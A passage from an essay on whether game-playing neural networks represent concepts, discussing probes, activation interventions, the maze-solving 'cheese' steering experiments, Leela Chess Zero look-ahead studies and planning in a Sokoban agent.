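| A square of the same colour as one's own king's | 100% | 8.6% |

The first label fits its feature almost perfectly. The last also has perfect precision, but its feature is inactive on more than 90% of the squares the label covers. A feature for squares from which a bishop could check the king would give a similar result, since all those squares are the same colour as the king's square. Lin and colleagues think low recall often means that the network makes finer distinctions than their rules do. For instance, it may have several features for different kinds of mate threat that people describe with one phrase.

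Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. The two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. So people find these features easier to understand than neurons, though the names they choose may still be wrong. Some features made no sense to anyone, perhaps because the method rebuilds the network's computation imperfectly or because people can't see the pattern.

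Editing a feature is a stricter test of its label. In one position, White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. Lin and colleagues had identified a feature that marks squares an enemy rook defends along its row. It was active on the neighbouring square g7 but not on h7. When they copied its activity to h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. One would expect this drop if the network now treated the pawn as defended, though this is only one edit in one position.

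### Fair approximation or mere translation?

When a human label such as "king safety" fits a network's state imperfectly, we can understand the mismatch in two ways. The state may have a definite content that the label approximates and a better description would match more closely. Or the label may be only a convenient translation, in which case other labels would do equally well and no fact about the network favours one of them.

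The case for approximation starts from AlphaZero, whose network encodes much that people recognise even though, as McGrath and colleagues stress, it never saw a human game and nothing in its objective encouraged human-like play. A forum post, *asot natural abstractions and alphazero*, relates this to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners in the same environment tend to arrive at the same concepts.

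Probes are weaker evidence that agents share human concepts than they seem, because they test only for human concepts. The patterns found without labels are better evidence, but the clearest ones concern pieces, moves and captures. The rules of chess define these, so any strong player has to track them. The rules don't mention king safety, and players could divide it into concepts in many ways.

Othello-GPT, the network from the previous section, shows that the choice between two sets of labels can have a factual answer. It is a sequence model, not an agent trained by reward, so it serves only as a comparison. Linear probes classify its discs much better as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, than as black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels, but only "mine" and "yours" match how the network stores the board.

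Researchers could have missed this by choosing the wrong positions. If Black had been the player to move in all of them, "mine" and "black" would have applied to the same discs, and both probes would have worked. So researchers need to test labels on positions where the labels differ, such as A and B in the table of unsafe kings. If an agent reliably defends its king in A and not in B, and one internal state causes it to do so, then 2a + s is the better description of that state. If instead the number of attackers affects one kind of decision and the missing pawns affect another, then "unsafe king" is only our summary and doesn't correspond to anything in the network.

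Probe scores alone are a poor guide, because they also depend on the type of probe. Lomasov and colleagues used three types of probe to detect knight outposts in the same chess network and obtained accuracies of about 84%, 80% and 62%.

If a label is a fair approximation, correcting it should also improve its fit on new positions. For example, the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors in White's favour in positions where White could take Black's queen. A label that accounts for such captures should therefore fit better, and researchers using other methods should arrive at the same correction. If the label is only a translation, rival labels should fit equally well even on positions chosen to separate them, or the corrections should become a long list of special cases.

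Leela's several narrow features for mate threats might all feed into one later step that makes the network defend against mate, in which case "mate threat" would be a good name for what they jointly represent. Or each might affect different moves and never combine with the others. To find out, researchers would have to change the features one at a time and see whether the same defensive moves become more or less likely.

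## How can one tell that an agent uses a decoded state?

A probe can decode a feature that the agent never uses. Interventions can reveal this, but they can also mislead.

### A feature that the output ignores

Imagine a tiny network that plays Pong and has only two activations before its output. The first, a, is the height of the ball minus the height of the agent's paddle. The second, c, is the number of points the agent has scored, from 0 to 21. The output is

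u = a + max(0, c − 30),

and the paddle moves up if u is positive and down if it is negative. Since c never exceeds 21 in a real game, the second term is always zero.

A linear probe can decode the score from this network perfectly, and no control task would cast doubt on the result. But the score does not affect how the paddle moves. If the ball is 4 units below the paddle, the paddle moves the same way whether the agent has 12 points or any other score.

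| Edit | a | c | Score according to the probe | u | Paddle moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 12 | 12 | −4 | down |
| Set c to 3 | −4 | 3 | 3 | −4 | down |
| Set a to 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 | up |
| Set c to 40 | −4 | 40 | 40 | 6 | up |

Setting c to 3 changes the probe's output and nothing else, so the agent doesn't use the score. Setting c to 40 moves the paddle, but only because no game produces that value. A researcher who tried only 40 would wrongly conclude that the agent uses the score to move the paddle.

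Real networks can carry unused information too. Maia-2's activations contained enough information to find the best move even when the network blundered. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a study in which researchers removed properties from a network's activations and measured the effect on behaviour. A probe's accuracy in reading a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

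### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property, with an experiment for each. Harding wrote about language models, but the conditions apply to any system whose outputs one can rate as better or worse. For a chess network and the property "this knight is pinned", they look like this:

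1. *Information.* The activations carry information about the pin. A probe tests this by predicting pins in held-out positions.
2. *Use.* The network uses this information to choose moves. The test is to *ablate* it, which means editing the activations so that probes become less certain about the pin. The network's moves should get worse.
3. *Misrepresentation.* The activations can be wrong about the pin. The test starts from a position where the network made a mistake and *corrects* the activations, so that probes move towards the true answer. The network's move should improve.

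A probe that gives a pin a probability of 0.95 leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit at a probability of 0.5.

The output also has to change in a way that fits the property. Harding illustrates this with a language model that must continue "the man with the children" with "is" or "are". If an edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the two words should become about equally likely. A switch from "is" to "was" would make the output worse, but it would be unrelated to whether the subject is singular or plural. Similarly, if an edit removes a chess network's information about a pin, the network should misjudge moves that depend on the pinned knight. If it also blunders in positions without knights, the edit has probably damaged something else.

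To guard against such damage, Harding adds a control condition: probes for other properties must give nearly the same outputs after the edit as before. Researchers can't check every property, so they have to choose those that might explain the result in another way. They also don't know exactly how the later layers decode the pin, if they do. An edit could change one probe's output but leave the information in a form that those layers can still use. Harding therefore asks that the edit affect every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the later layers, which in practice means training several probes.

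The third condition concerns error. In Harding's example, a language model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving the activations towards "noun" should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reverses the test by copying activations from an input that has a property into one that lacks it, to see whether the model then treats the second input as having the property. An error produced this way shows that the model would act on a false state if it had one, but only Harding's correction can show that such a state caused a mistake the model made by itself.

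In some ways the criteria suit game agents better than language models. The rules or the console's memory supply exact labels, and the reward provides a ready-made measure of good play. But the reward for a chess move may come 40 moves later, so researchers have to judge the move with a strong program or by playing many games on from the position. An agent's search could also override its edited network, much as the Hex agent's search overrode its network early in training. In a position that is already won, the result may stay the same even if an edit removes something the agent normally uses.

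### Four criteria from neuroscience

In *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) propose four criteria for saying that brain activity represents something. Two of them, *correspondence* with the thing represented and a *causal effect on behaviour*, are close to Harding's *information* and *use*.

The third is *exclusivity*, which requires the activity to contribute something to behaviour that no other activity does, so that blocking it blocks the behaviour. Harding doesn't require exclusivity, and it looks too strict for neural networks. If a network stores the ball's position in two places and either is enough to guide the paddle, removing one copy may have no effect, but it would be odd to conclude that the network doesn't represent the ball. Researchers can avoid this problem by treating both copies as a single state, but then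 they have to find every copy.

The fourth criterion, *teleology*, requires the activity to serve a purpose, because without one a mismatch with the world isn't a mistake. For example, many animals flee from a dark shape that rapidly grows larger. Their neural activity corresponds to the growing shape, but most researchers would say that it represents something dangerous, because the animals have no reason to flee from a pattern of light. Baker, Lansdell and Kording allow the purpose to come either from what evolution or learning selected the activity to do, or from the whole animal's goals. The neuroscience criteria therefore require a justification for the purpose, whereas Harding takes the task as given and leaves its justification to others.

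### Removing, adding and copying

Researchers can *remove* a feature by fitting a linear probe, erasing the probe's direction from the activations, fitting a new probe to what remains, and repeating until no linear probe succeeds. If the agent then plays worse, it used something in the erased directions, though perhaps not the feature the probes were trained to detect. Suppose a probe for threats reads z₁ and a probe for king safety reads z₁ + z₂. With activations of (3, 1), their readings are 3 and 4. Erasing z₁ leaves (0, 1), and the readings fall to 0 and 1. If the agent now neglects its king, the cause may be the change to the king-safety feature rather than the loss of the threat feature.

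A common control removes the same number of directions at random. This shows whether the loss is greater than a random removal of that size would cause, but it can't distinguish the effect of removing threats from the effect of removing king safety. A removal that has no effect can also mislead. Harding points out that nonlinear probes can sometimes still find the feature afterwards, so later layers might too, or a backup elsewhere in the network may take over.

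*Adding a direction* allows a more specific prediction than worse play. A researcher can push the activations towards "pinned" and predict which moves will become more likely. But the push can be too strong, as with the score of 40. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes an experiment on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. So the later layers connect this feature with the bridge, but the experiment gives little evidence about what the feature does at the strengths that ordinary text produces.

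Smaller edits reduce this danger, and so does comparing the edit with equally large edits in random directions. The intervention on the IRIS world model lacked this comparison. Harding also suggests searching for the edit with a method that penalises any change in the outputs of other probes.

*Patching* means running the network on a second position and copying some of the resulting activations into its run on the first. The evidence about future moves in chess networks relies on this method. The network itself produces the copied activations, although it may never have combined them with the rest of the first position. If the agent's move changes, the copied activations carry some difference between the positions that affects its choice. To identify that difference, the researcher needs two positions that differ in only one relevant respect, which are hard to construct under the rules of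 chess.

Harding raises the further problem that patching can't identify false states unless researchers already know which states are true. For example, patching from a position with a pinned knight inserts "pinned" only if the network represented the knight as pinned there. If it didn't, the patch copies the mistake.

### The mouse and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to redirect a game agent by editing its activations. The agent sees a small colour picture of a maze and steers a mouse, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. It was trained with PPO on 100,000 mazes, all of which had the cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right corner.

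When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. Mini and colleagues studied 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside its training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, and did so more often when the cheese was close to the decision square or the corner.

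One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly lines up with the maze. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 whose activations were high where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from the same channels in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

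For comparison, they also replaced 11 channels chosen at random from the rest. The table gives the average change in the agent's move probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese channels. But replacing these channels also had the larger effect when the cheese hadn't moved, so they may carry other information about the maze.

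Next, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5. Although they changed only one of 32,768 activations, the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked towards the place in the maze that matched the edited activation. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the path to that square. For a path of three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, this is the cube root of 0.432, or about 0.76.

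In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647, and setting an activation in each of the 11 channels to +1 gave 0.695. These averages are the probability of a right step in a typical single move. At 0.695 per move, the mouse has less than a 3% chance of walking ten squares without a wrong move, though it may still arrive by a detour. Small pushes to many channels worked better than one large push. This is encouraging, because if the effect were purely an artifact of extreme values, the large push would more likely have worked better.

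Putting real cheese on the target square worked even better, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. The 11 channels therefore fail the exclusivity criterion, although they clearly affect where the mouse goes.

The edits worked worst for targets far from the route to the top right. When the researchers copied the channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. This is only weak evidence against their interpretation of the channels, because the agent also often ignores real cheese in such places, where it never had to go in training.

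In another experiment, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference between the two sets of activations from the network's activations. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference instead had no effect. This result fits better with a state that marks where the cheese is than with one that sets how strongly the agent pursues it, because adding the second kind might be expected to strengthen the pursuit. However, the pursuit may already have been as strong as it could get.

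So the channels carry information about the cheese, the agent uses them, and researchers can make it act as though there were cheese on an empty square. The experiments don't include Harding's correction, which would require checking the channels in mazes where the agent missed the cheese. If the channels marked the wrong square, and correcting them sent the agent to the cheese, they would have misrepresented where the cheese was. If they already marked the right square, the failure must have another cause.

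### What each kind of evidence supports

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use and usability* that probes and interventions support different claims about representation. Scientists use "representation" for states that carry information, for states whose information is in a form the system could use, and for states that the system does use. Linear probes give evidence that information is in a usable form, and interventions give evidence that the system uses it. The paper treats neither of these last two senses as the correct one, because they serve different research.

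The senses of "represent" differ in how they handle error. If representing only means carrying information, the disjunction problem returns, and a brain area that responds to both faces and a face-like electrical socket makes no mistake. If we assume that the area's task is to recognise people, its response to the socket is an error. If we also know how the state affects behaviour, we can trace a particular failure, such as a hand closing on empty air, to that state.

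Even then, knowing that a state causes an action doesn't settle what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain makes it snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether the activity there represents food or small moving objects. Baker, Lange and colleagues also distinguish misrepresentation from *misuse*. Someone wearing goggles that shift the view, like the ball throwers in Nanay's example, still has all the information about where things are, but acting on it sends their hand to the wrong place.

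*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes sufficient conditions for representation. A state must carry information about a feature, and the system must be able to use that information to behave towards the feature in ways that hold up when circumstances change slightly. The state must also be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Yetman deliberately does not require the behaviour to succeed, since a person who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map of Toronto.

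Success semantics can accept this. On this account, the person acts as if the city were turned round, since they would arrive if it were, so their belief about the streets is false even if the map is accurate. Yetman's conditions provide no way to tell this false belief from a correct state that the person misuses.

The information an activation carries and the agent's use of it are not enough to give it a truth condition. Suppose a Pong agent has an activation h that follows the height of the opponent's paddle, and it moves its own paddle to h. In normal play, the opponent's paddle and the ball are almost always at nearly the same height, so h carries information about both, and removing h would ruin the agent's play whichever of them it represents. Now suppose the opponent's paddle stays at a height of 40 while the ball flies past at 90. Then h is correct but misused if it represents the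 opponent's paddle, and false if it represents the ball. The information h carries and the way the agent uses it are the same in both cases.

Harding's correction test does favour one reading. Setting h to 90 would help the agent meet the ball, so h counts as misrepresenting the ball's height, while the other label leaves nothing to correct. But whether a change helps depends on the measure of good play, so this reading again relies on success. The test also doesn't single out one content. If the ball is falling and will reach the agent's side at 70, setting h to 70 would help even more, which suggests that h represents where the ball will arrive.

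Harding acknowledges that the three criteria don't determine exactly what the content is, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) suggests that other philosophical theories could supply different tests. It isn't even certain that h has a truth condition, because h could be an instruction to move the paddle to a certain height. Such an instruction would also carry information about the ball and guide the agent, but it would be neither true nor false.

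## Does a chess network represent moves not yet played?

A chess network can play well even with search switched off. It may do so by working out some later moves internally, which would be *look-ahead*, or it may only recognise the kinds of position in which a move such as giving up a knight tends to work. McGrath and colleagues decoded mate threats from AlphaZero's network, but these threats depend on a single unplayed move, and the probes couldn't show that the network used the information.

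### Leela without its search

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without search, so each move came from a single pass through the network. A bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs. The network was trained to imitate searches by an earlier version, so it would have learned any look-ahead because that helped reproduce the results of search.

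The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token with its own list of 768 activations. In every layer, 24 *attention heads* pass information between squares. For each pair of squares, a head computes a number, the attention entry, which sets how much one square receives from the other. The score of a move depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Information about a later move can therefore affect the current move's score only if it reaches one of these two squares.

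Look-ahead should matter most in positions that are hard to judge at a glance. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line. They kept those that Leela solved and a far smaller network did not, provided that the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The results therefore mostly concern sacrifices, and the effects were generally weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

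Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move. The third move is thus the player's own next turn, after the opponent's reply.

### One puzzle, square by square

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

Jenner and colleagues used patching to find where the network stores information about why the knight move is good. They made a second version of the position, changing only h6 in a way that barely affected the small network's move probabilities but cut Leela's probability for the winning move to less than 10%. Then they copied activations from the altered position into the network's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much less likely the knight move became.

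| Square | Role in the puzzle | Layers where patching it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| h6 | The only difference between the two boards | Early |
| h4 | Where the rook will give mate | Middle |
| g6 | Where the knight lands now | Late |

The effects at h6 and g6 are expected, because every difference between the two runs starts at h6 and the network computes the score of the knight move partly from g6. But the knight doesn't move to h4, and the rook arrives there only on the third move.

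The same order appeared across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the network's support for the winning move by its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

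In puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, the reply's square had no comparable effect. One might expect it to matter if the network simulated the line move by move. Jenner and colleagues are not sure why it didn't, but suggest that the replies may be too obvious, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse.

### From the third move back to the first

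Information stored at h4 can affect the knight move only if the network carries it to g6 or to the knight's starting square. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of that head's 4,096 attention entries was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example).

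They then set this single entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. This contrast disappeared when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, so the head may do something else in those positions.

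Another group of heads seems to help work out what the third move achieves. Each head's attention follows the moves of one type of piece, and Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In a puzzle like the example, Jenner and colleagues would block all information leaving h4 through the rook heads, except to d4, where the rook now stands. Such cuts lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move. Making the same cuts in the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

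The importance of the square alone doesn't easily explain this result, because the heads that matter are those for a piece that hasn't arrived there yet. The result suggests that the network uses information about what a rook would do on h4.

Finally, Jenner and colleagues fitted a probe for the third move. It gives each square y a score that depends on two lists of activations, one from y and one from the square t where the first move lands:

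score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c.

Here U and V are matrices that compress each list of 768 activations to 32 numbers, and c is a constant. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. Using activations after layer 12, it correctly predicted the third move's landing square in 92% of held-out puzzles, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

We can't determine from the probe exactly what the activations are about. In these puzzles, Leela finds the best line and would go on to play it, so "the best third move" and "the move Leela will play" pick out the same square. The state could therefore be a prediction or an intention. "A square where a rook would be strong if the pawn left its file" may often pick out that square too, although this phrase describes the present board.

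### Longer lines and rival lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had only a small effect, and probes predicted that square only slightly better from Leela than from a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

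The size of the effect depended heavily on where the pieces landed. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece the player had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square, as in the knight puzzle. It was weakest when the player's next move went to the square the opponent had just moved to. This pattern held for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. Head 12 in layer 12 was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, and another head in the same layer was more important in lines that didn't.

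Cruz takes the repeated pattern as a sign that the network uses similar mechanisms at different distances, but leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The content of the network's states depends less on the answer than on whether a state about the later move guides the choice of the first one, and under what conditions that choice succeeds. People also recognise some mates from memory without calculating them, and they still have beliefs about those mates that can be false.

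The original study followed only one line per puzzle. To test whether the network represents several lines, Cruz found 609 puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, leading to separate lines A and B. Patching the third move's square in line B often raised the odds of the first move in line A, and vice versa.

This suggests that the network keeps information about both lines at once, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the probability of B's first move will raise the probabilities of other moves, including A's first move, even if the network evaluates the two lines separately. Cruz's attention results are consistent with separate evaluation, since head 12 seemed to process each line without passing information between them. The groups of puzzles were also small,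 with 36 to 111 in each.

Cruz also noticed that in some puzzles this head passed information back along the best line even when Leela chose a different move.

### Forgotten puzzles

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found many puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at some layer of Leela but not in the final output. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*. To find each layer's top move, they fed that layer's activations directly to the policy head, skipping all later layers. With selection criteria much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved.

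In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table gives the probabilities of this move and of the quiet queen move that Leela finally rates higher.

| After layer | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (final) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The network already ranks the capture first after one layer, when it can hardly have worked out the mate. Early layers tend to favour captures, so they will sometimes pick a winning sacrifice by luck. When the layers' policies played against one another, those from layers 5 to 11 reached ratings of only about 1,000 to 1,100, compared with 2,268 for the full network. So finding the right move in a middle layer doesn't show that it came from look-ahead.

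The researchers therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect, though smaller than in solved puzzles. By their measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test this way. Probes found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles and 90% of solved ones. In the example, cutting the single attention entry in head 12 reduced the final probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

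They also tested how often the right move in a late layer depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move was still on top one layer before the end. Cutting the entry in head 12 removed the move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting the other 4,095 entries did so in 9.8%. Also cutting the corresponding entry in a second head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. For many of the puzzles, though, the tests haven't shown that look-ahead was necessary.

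Leela seems to lose the right move because its late layers increasingly favor safe play. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them Leela plays a quiet move instead. The quiet move is a mistake by the standard of Leela's own training. When the researchers ran the search that supplies its training targets, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average.

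### Does the network know that the move wins?

Leela's value head seems consistent with the search. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it assigns a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the one after Leela's move. This doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents the right move as better when it plays another.

But the network evaluates the positions before and after a move as separate inputs. In the queen puzzle, the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the capture and 99.8% after it. On average, its estimate rises from 21.6% at the puzzle position to 75.6% after the right move. The network can therefore recognise many of these wins once the first move has been played, but this doesn't show that it recognised them when it had to choose that move.

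An intervention gives more direct evidence about the preference for safe play. The researchers found a direction in the activations of layer 13 that makes the full network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats. When they pushed the activations the opposite way, Leela chose the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Pushes in random directions had much less effect on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles.

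The push may do more than release solutions that the network had already computed, because in that separate set it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward aggressive moves, so a general push towards aggression will find some solutions by itself. The push led Leela to solve 519 new puzzles but also to fail 129 that it had previously solved. The higher success rate on forgotten puzzles, 62.4% in the same set, still suggests that something in the network already favoured the right move there. A further test would push the activations and cut the entry in head 12 at the same time. If the recovered moves disappeared again, the push would have depended on look-ahead.

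### Content without the move

Suppose the knight puzzle had been one of the forgotten puzzles. The activations on h4 would still carry the information that a rook there gives mate, but Leela would play a quiet move and miss the win. The state on h4 would seem accurate even though Leela fails, which looks like a problem for success semantics.

A defender can reply that the state on h4 didn't cause the quiet move. It raised the probability of the knight move, but a preference for safety outweighed it. On this view, the state gets its content from the positions where it does cause the move, leading to sacrifices that succeed if the rook can give mate. The words "would cause" in Whyte's formula allow for this. Similarly, someone may believe that the ice on a pond will hold but be too frightened to step on it. The belief keeps its content because it would lead them to cross if they were less afraid.

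This reply works only if we can find the positions where the state governs the move without first deciding what the state represents. We can do this by intervening on the network. If cutting the entry from h4 to g6 changes Leela's choice, the information it carried made the difference, whatever its content was. On this reply, a state that never governs a move has no content, which is a limit, though it seems right for the score in the imaginary Pong network.

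The state must also be of the same kind in both sets of positions, or the solved puzzles can't determine what it represents in the forgotten ones. The evidence is encouraging, because the same squares and the same head matter in both. But the researchers fitted separate probes to the forgotten puzzles, so the third move could be encoded differently there. A stricter test would be to fit a probe only on solved puzzles and check whether it works on forgotten ones.

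It also matters which system counts as the agent. When Leela runs with its search, the policy network only guides the choice of move. The full engine solved 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of 8 positions and 97.8% with 800. Using the policy from one layer before the end, the engine solved 75.3% with 8 positions. The late shift towards safety therefore delays the right move but rarely prevents it. A state that raises the move's probability from 1.0% to 5.8% doesn't change what the network alone would play, but it could lead the search to the winning move sooner, so it may still help to cause a successful action by the full engine.

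These points answer the objection that an overridden state can have no content. They don't establish what its content is, because the studies provide little evidence about cases where the state leads to failure. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved. The sacrifice works in all of them, so the move's success can't show whether the state represents "a rook on h4 will give mate" or some other condition that holds throughout, such as "this is the kind of position where sacrifices work". Distinguishing these requires positions where the state governs the move but there is no mate.

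Patching could create cases in which the state's supposed truth condition doesn't hold. Jenner and colleagues copied activations from the altered position into the original one. A researcher could instead copy the activations on h4 from the original position into the altered one, where the knight move is bad. If Leela then gave up the knight for nothing, the state would have led to failure in such a case.

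Applying Harding's correction test to mistakes that Leela makes by itself would give better evidence. Jenner and colleagues left such positions out because including them required knowing which line the network was following. A probe fitted on solved puzzles might identify that line. If it predicted a rook move to h4 whenever Leela wrongly gave up a knight on g6, and correcting the activations on h4 stopped the sacrifice, the case for a false state would be much stronger.

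## Is a Sokoban agent's plan a prediction or an intention?

When Leela's activations pick out h4, they could be a prediction that the rook will go there or an intention to move it there. Unlike a prediction, an intention that fails is unfulfilled rather than false. The puzzle game Sokoban is a good test case for the difference because researchers have decoded an agent's route through a whole level, changed the route by editing activations, and traced how the network builds it.

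### An agent that thinks between moves

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from 250 million moves. Its training was *model-free*, so it had no simulator for trying out moves, unlike AlphaZero, which uses one to search.

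The agent is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 activations for every square and updates them using the activations of that square and its neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. It keeps its memory between moves, so it can continue an earlier computation.

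### Reading the plan off the board

Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes for two features of each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also have the value "never". The labels come from what the agent did in the rest of the level.

A probe for one square received only that square's 32 activations, yet it did far better than a probe on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of the route at the square it concerns. The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. In one level, the arrows first followed a tempting but unworkable route, then switched to a longer one that worked.

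When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' F1 scores rose from tick to tick. They take this as a sign that the plan was improving. But the scores measure agreement with what the agent later did, so the rise shows that the plan was settling, and an agent that stuck to a bad plan would also get a perfect score.

Other results do link thinking time to better play. In Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, six extra thinking steps raised the success rate of another DRC agent by 4.7%. The agent also gave itself time to think by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. At the start of these circles, the F1 score of the decoded plan averaged 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments elsewhere, and it then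 rose faster than usual. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. The network could behave this way without representing that its plan is incomplete, since it may just keep walking until some push has enough support.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) reused the probes on new Sokoban agents that run through their layers only once per move. A four-layer agent began with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the two-layer one caught up over the next few moves and played almost as well.

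### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its direction for the move into the long route at one square. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

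| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates of the random edits on the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so some of these edits worked quite often. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent abandon it. But the probe's edits worked much more reliably, and they specified only the start of the long route, while the network computed the rest.

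These levels were handmade and fairly simple. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single steps of the plan in difficult standard levels by setting the probe's output for the new direction to a chosen strength.

| Probe | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
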